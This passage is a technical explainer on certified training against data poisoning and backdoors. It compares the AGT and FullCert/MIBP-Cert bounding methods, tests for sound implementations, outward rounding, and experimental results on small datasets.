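| 7 | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
| 14 | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

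Interval arithmetic gave a width of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds. Solving each step exactly reduced the width by 42%, and solving all 14 steps together reduced it by 95%. For this model, most of the looseness comes from bounding the steps separately. Part of the difference is due to the budget, because the single-step programs must allow a new flipped label in every batch.

Relaxing the binary variables widens the result far more here than relaxing the products. With all 14 steps in one program, relaxing the products widens the result from 15.3 to 16.6, while relaxing the binary variables widens it to 201.9. The model has no hidden layer, so its binary variables represent only the flipped labels and the hinge loss. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the relaxations would rank for a ReLU network.

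The time limit probably affected some of the middle rows. At three steps per window, the exact program gives slightly looser bounds than its relaxation, which could not happen if the solver had finished every problem. Seven steps also give wider bounds than five. The full program is faster than the windows of several steps, probably because it starts from known weights, while later windows start from a box.

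With only 128 possible flips, Sosnin and colleagues could also retrain the model for each one. Every endpoint of the exact program's intervals matched the result of some flip. Retraining is simpler in such a small case, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large as more flips are allowed. In their later work on whole training runs, Sosnin and colleagues let the attacker flip more of the 100 labels in another half-moons dataset. Within an hour, the solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only for budgets of up to five flips. For larger budgets, it still gave a sound bound.

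### How the two groups compare their methods

Lorenz and colleagues say that earlier methods, including the first version of AGT, lose precision after every layer and produce intervals that can only grow. They claim that MIBP-Cert gives tighter and more stable bounds and supports categorical features and complex constraints. They also state that AGT and MIBP-Cert can limit the number of altered samples only when the whole dataset forms one batch. That last statement is too strict, because a bound that allows n changes per batch also covers n changes in the whole dataset, though loosely.

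Sosnin and colleagues regard *MIBP-Cert*, by Lorenz and colleagues, as a special case of their own framework, AGT. They say that MIBP-Cert allows all training samples to be altered within fixed limits and solves one step at a time, while AGT also covers removal, replacement, several steps per program, relaxations and polytopes. This description fits the MIBP-Cert experiments on half-moons, iris flowers and breast cancer well, but the paper's general definition also permits a limit on the number of altered samples. The constraints for a single step are nearly the same in both frameworks. MIBP-Cert has been tested on small ReLU networks, whereas Sosnin and colleagues have published results from their exact programs only for linear models.

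## Testing an implementation and judging its certificates

One wrong sign in the code can make a certificate false while the output still looks plausible. Several papers in this area print formulas that would give unsound bounds if implemented as written. Most such errors show up in a few simple tests.

### Tests of the whole training step

The simplest test is to allow no poisoning and check that, after every step, both ends of each parameter interval equal the weight from the nominal run. In the running example, starting from w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.5, both ends must be 1.0274375 for w1 and 0.554875 for w2, apart from rounding in the last digits. A correct implementation can still widen the box if a hidden unit's input is exactly 0, because the sound rule then sets that unit's switch to [0, 1].

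This test can't detect code that mixes up lower and upper endpoints, because the two are equal. The next test therefore increases n, ε or ν while keeping the incoming box fixed. With plain intervals, each increase must leave every new interval the same or wider. CROWN can break this rule even when its bounds are still valid. If the input to a ReLU lies in [−1, 1.1], the usual choice is slope 1, which gives a lower bound of −1. If the input lies in the wider interval [−1.2, 1.1], the usual choice is slope 0, and the lower bound rises to 0. Intersecting with IBP fixes this example, because IBP gives a lower bound of 0 in both cases.

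The third test is to train normally on poisoned data. Each poisoned run must use the same initial weights and the same order of samples as the nominal run, with at most n altered samples per batch. If any weight is outside its interval after any step, the bound is unsound. The alterations should include random changes, extreme values and changes optimised to push a chosen weight up or down.

An implementation can pass this test and still be wrong, because loose bounds can hide errors. Under bounded poisoning in the running example, the interval for the new w2 ends at 0.6872, but no permitted run exceeds 0.6539. No permitted attack would therefore reveal an error that lowered the upper end by 0.03.

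It therefore helps to include a case where the bounds should be exact. With squared error, known starting weights and changes only to labels, each gradient is linear in the label, so some permitted relabelling reaches each end of each interval. For n = 1 and ν = 0.1 from the midpoint of the box, the new weights must lie in

w1: [1.0224375, 1.0324375]

w2: [0.544875, 0.564875]

Changing A's label to 1.1 gives both upper ends, and changing it to 0.9 gives both lower ends, so any error that moves an end inwards is immediately visible in this example.

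### Checking each stage by brute force

The running example has three uncertain numbers per sample, so a grid of 101 values for each takes about a million evaluations. One can compute the hidden value, the output, the loss derivative and both gradients at every grid point and compare them with the intervals from the same stage. The first three intervals should match the grid's extremes when the code multiplies endpoints. The gradient intervals can be wider, as long as they contain every gradient computed on the grid.

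Checking stages separately can reveal errors that no test of the whole step would find. For example, the code might wrongly fix each ReLU switch at its state in the nominal run. A test for this error starts from the midpoint weights and changes B's input to −0.05, so that the unit is off for the clean sample. The attacker can raise the input to 0.05, which turns the unit on and gives a gradient for w1 of −0.04875, outside the faulty code's bound of [0, 0].

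The averaged bound still contains every possible result. Poisoning A lowers the computed bound on its gradient from −0.5 to −0.605, so the averaging rule selects A and puts the lower end at −0.3025, which is below the lowest average any attack can produce, about −0.274. The unsound bound on B therefore goes unnoticed until there is a batch in which B's gradient matters more.

The table lists this error and four others, with a test that reveals each and a case in which it stays hidden.

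| Error | How it shows | When it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped ends in the final subtraction | The lower end exceeds the upper end after the first poisoned step | No poisoning |
| Sorting by magnitude under removal | The ends cross when all gradients are negative | All gradients are positive |
| Clipping the bounds but not the nominal run | The nominal weights leave the box without poisoning | κ is larger than every gradient |
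| Fixing the ReLU state | A per-sample gradient leaves its interval | Another sample determines the averaged bound |
| Ordinary rounding | Weights leave the box by a few units in the last digit | The bounds are loose |

Swapped ends are more dangerous once the incoming box has some width, because the resulting box can look valid. In the running example, they give [0.9476, 1.1106] for w1 and [0.4872, 0.6265] for w2. A clean step from w1 = 1.1 and w2 = 0.4 gives a new w2 of about 0.467, which is below the lower bound of 0.4872. Checking the widths also reveals the mistake, because this box is narrower than the incoming one and, by the width identity, a plain interval update can never narrow a box.

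Sorting by magnitude affects both ends of the interval. For w1 with one sample removed, it selects B's lower end, −0.0589, and A's upper end, −0.272, so the computed lower bound is above the upper bound. With gradients of both signs, the bounds may be in the right order and still be wrong.

A test for the clipping error needs a κ that changes a gradient. With κ = 0.5, a clean step from the midpoint takes w2 to 0.529875 with clipping and to 0.554875 without it. The new w1 is the same either way because A's gradient for w1 is exactly −0.5, so a test that checked only w1 would miss the error.

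### Outward rounding

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and normally round each result to the nearest number they can store. This rounding can lower an upper bound or raise a lower bound. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and an upper bound of 1.00 should rise by 0.004 at each step. Each sum rounds back to 1.00, so after 100 steps the bound is still 1.00 when it should be 1.40.

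Outward rounding rounds lower ends down and upper ends up. In this example, the upper end rises to 1.01 after one step and to 2.00 after 100. The bound is sound but loose, because each step adds 0.01 instead of 0.004. Machine learning usually uses numbers with about seven decimal digits, so each operation loosens the bound far less.

Processors generally have rounding modes that can round each end of an interval outwards. If a library gives no access to them, one can move each end outwards to the next number the computer can store. This is enough after a single addition or multiplication, but not after a long sum, where many errors may accumulate. For a sum of m products in 32-bit arithmetic, the total error is at most about m · 6 · 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the products' absolute values. Adding this amount to the interval's radius gives a sound bound for any order of additions. Functions such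 as the exponential need their own error limits.

A certificate can cover either training in exact arithmetic or training as the computer performs it. Training on a computer introduces rounding errors, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time. To cover such runs, the bound needs a margin for the errors in training as well as for those in its own calculation.

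FullCert does not round outward. Lorenz and colleagues consider the effect negligible in practice and note that earlier certifiers have the same limitation. Like FullCert, AGT runs on PyTorch.

Their belief is plausible, but a strict proof would need a noticeable margin for rounding error. For a hidden unit with 784 inputs between 0 and 1, the worst-case rounding error is about 0.00005 times the sum of the absolute weights. Changing every input by 0.0001, the limit in their experiment on handwritten digits, can change the unit's value by 0.0001 times the same sum. The margin could therefore be almost half as large as the effect of the attack. Actual rounding errors are much smaller because they partly cancel and most pixels in these images are black.

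Repeating a failed test in 64-bit arithmetic can show whether rounding or a programming error caused the failure. A discrepancy caused by rounding should become many millions of times smaller, while one caused by a programming error should stay about the same.

### From a box to a certified prediction

After training, the final parameter box contains the weights of every permitted run. To certify a prediction, one runs the test input through the network with these interval weights, which gives an interval for each class's logit. If one class's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, every model in the box predicts that class.

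Sosnin and colleagues distinguish two certificates. A prediction is certified stable if no weights in the box change it, and certified correct if it also matches the true label. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs whose predictions are certified correct, so it can't exceed the nominal model's accuracy, even when most predictions are certified stable.

For regression, the certificate is an interval for the output. For backdoor attacks, the test input must also range over every permitted trigger, because the attacker acts both before and after training.

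The first AGT paper misprints its formula for the set of possible predictions. Sosnin and colleagues intend to exclude a class if the upper end of its interval is below the lower end of another class's interval, but the printed condition compares the upper end with the lower end of the same interval. When intervals have positive width, this condition excludes no class, so code that follows it would certify nothing. With no poisoning, every interval has zero width, so the condition excludes every class and the code would certify even wrong predictions. The main text describes the rule correctly.

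A bound for a test set is usually the average of the bounds for each input. This is sound but can be loose, because it allows different worst-case weights for each input when an attacker can produce only one model. Collective certificates, which consider all the inputs together, are tighter but take more computation.

### Why a failed certificate does not prove an attack

Suppose the running example must output more than 0.42 for x = 1. After one step under bounded poisoning, the interval box has lower bounds of 0.9106 for w1 and 0.4265 for w2. Their product is 0.388, so the certificate fails. The exact ranges of the new weights start at 0.9256 and 0.4576, whose product is 0.4236, so no attack can push the output below 0.42. The certificate failed only because the box was too wide.

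Even exact parameter intervals can cause such failures, because the box includes combinations of weight values that never occur together. In the earlier experiment with 128 half-moon points and one flipped label, Sosnin and colleagues still found a small gap between the region where they could certify predictions and the region where no flip changed them. The final bound on the logits can be loose too.

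Proving that a model is vulnerable requires an actual dataset that causes the error. The true accuracy under the worst permitted attack lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest attack found. If these two numbers are far apart, either the bound is loose or the attack is weak, and one can't tell which from the gap alone.

### Attacks compared with the AGT bounds

Sosnin and colleagues tried three kinds of attack. On the household electricity data, they tried to maximize a target such as the sum of two weights. At every step, they picked 2,000 samples at random and used projected gradient descent to alter the features by up to 0.02. This method repeatedly changes the data in the direction that increases the target and trims any change that exceeds the limit. The poisoned weights stayed close to those of the nominal run, well within the boxes.

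The second attack was meant to stop the model from learning one sample. It gave n samples in each batch that sample's features but random labels. A variant gave them the correct label instead, which made the model learn the sample faster and so tested the lower bound on the loss. Gradients were clipped at κ = 0.05 during training. In all runs the loss stayed within the bounds, but no attack brought it close to them.

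For the third attack, Sosnin and colleagues labelled random images of diseased retinas as healthy. Accuracy fell significantly but stayed above the certified minimum.

These results support the soundness of the code but are weaker evidence of how tight the bounds are, because all three attacks chose their samples at random. A stronger attacker would look for the most influential samples.

### What FullCert certified

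In June 2024, Lorenz and colleagues tested FullCert on two binary tasks. The networks had three layers and started from random weights, with about 50% accuracy. They trained on batches of 100 for up to 100 epochs. The attacker could alter every feature of every training sample and of the test input, but not the labels.

| Task | Training samples | Limit ε | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two half-moons | 1,000 | 0.001 | 75% |
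| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 9,831 | 0.0001 | 60% |

The method can do better on the half-moons than the three-layer result, since the two-layer networks in the comparison with MIBP-Cert reached 82.2% at the same ε.

The result for digits is modest because guessing would be right about half the time and the permitted changes are tiny. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the smallest change that an ordinary image file with 256 grey levels can store is about 0.004, which is 39 times the limit. The certificate covers small numerical disturbances of all the images at once, but it doesn't cover any change an attacker could make by editing such files.

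Training 100 epochs on the half-moons took 7.6 seconds with FullCert and 0.5 seconds without bounds. On the digits, one epoch took 2 seconds with bounds and 0.38 seconds without. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to their library, which was less optimised than PyTorch.

The FullCert paper also compares FullCert with BagFlip, a method that trains 1,000 models on random subsets of the data. BagFlip allows a small share of features or labels to change completely, while FullCert allows small changes to all features. Each method worked only under its own threat model. BagFlip's guarantees also hold only with high probability, and they apply to the ensemble rather than to a single, normally trained model.

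### What AGT certified

AGT limits the number of poisoned samples, which makes larger changes to each sample feasible. On the household data, Sosnin and colleagues obtained useful error bounds even when the attacker could slightly alter every sample in a batch (n = 10,000).

Two further experiments fine-tuned existing models. The network for the retinal scans had two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units. Sosnin and colleagues first trained it without the rarest disease, drusen, and then updated only the dense part with batches of 6,000 images that included possibly poisoned drusen images. With more than about 600 flipped labels per batch, one can no longer guarantee that fine-tuning improved the model, though it may well have.

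The share of the new data affected by 600 flips is unclear. In the main text of the first AGT paper, drusen images make up half of each batch, so the flips would affect a fifth of them. The appendix gives the share of new data as 30%, so the flips would affect a third.

Sosnin and colleagues also tested backdoor attacks on this model, with the same ε in training and at test time. Even without poisoning, certified accuracy fell below 50% at ε = 0.009. They conclude that the model is highly susceptible to altered test inputs, but a failed certificate doesn't prove this. They add that tighter verification of the test inputs would give stronger guarantees.

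The other fine-tuned model predicts steering angles from camera images. It was first trained on five driving videos, and Sosnin and colleagues then fine-tuned its dense layers on a sixth with difficult lighting. Fine-tuning reduced the error on the new video, but the guaranteed error rose with the number of altered labels, at a rate that depended strongly on ν. One tested attack changed 300 labels per batch by up to 0.01.

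The certificates differ in how many poisoned samples they cover. The last column below gives the number for an attacker who can choose where in the dataset to make the changes.

| Experiment | Permitted changes | Samples covered per batch | Samples covered in the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert, half-moons | Features by 0.001, also at test time | All | All |
| FullCert, digits | Features by 0.0001, also at test time | All | All |
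| AGT, retinal scans | Labels flipped | 600 of 6,000 | 600 |
| AGT, steering | Labels by 0.01 | 300 of 10,000 | 300 |

### Comparison with ensembles

Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with two other methods on all ten handwritten digits, with label flips as the only attack. The first was Levine and Feizi's partition ensemble, with 3,000 models. The second was Rosenfeld and colleagues' randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the training labels and gives guarantees for linear models.

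For AGT, they first reduced each image to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most. This step uses no labels, so flipped labels can't affect it. If the attacker could alter images too, the 32 directions might change and the certificate would no longer hold.

AGT certified more predictions than randomised smoothing only when the number of flips was small, and it never certified more than the ensemble. Multi-class classification is difficult for interval bounds, and Sosnin and colleagues trained for only three gradient steps, with three epochs and all 60,000 images in each batch. Because each batch was the whole dataset, n per batch equals n per dataset, so a gap between those two counts can't explain the result.

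The comparison is not perfectly controlled because the curves for the other methods come from the original papers and the models differ. Each member of the ensemble was larger than the network AGT certified. But Sosnin and colleagues themselves conclude that the ensemble gives stronger guarantees throughout.

Training the ensemble's 3,000 models takes about 20 hours in total, at 0.4 minutes each, while AGT takes a few seconds. The ensemble also needs 3,000 times as much storage as one model and has to run every model for each prediction. If the labels were divided equally without overlap, each model would get the labels of only 20 images. This can work for digits, but harder tasks may need far more labelled data per model.

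Sosnin and colleagues also argue that AGT, unlike partition ensembles, can certify against backdoors. Not all ensembles have this limitation, since BagFlip covers backdoor triggers. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining AGT with partition ensembles. A partition ensemble normally counts a model's vote as lost if the model trains on even one poisoned sample. If AGT could prove that the sample doesn't change the model's prediction, the vote would still count.
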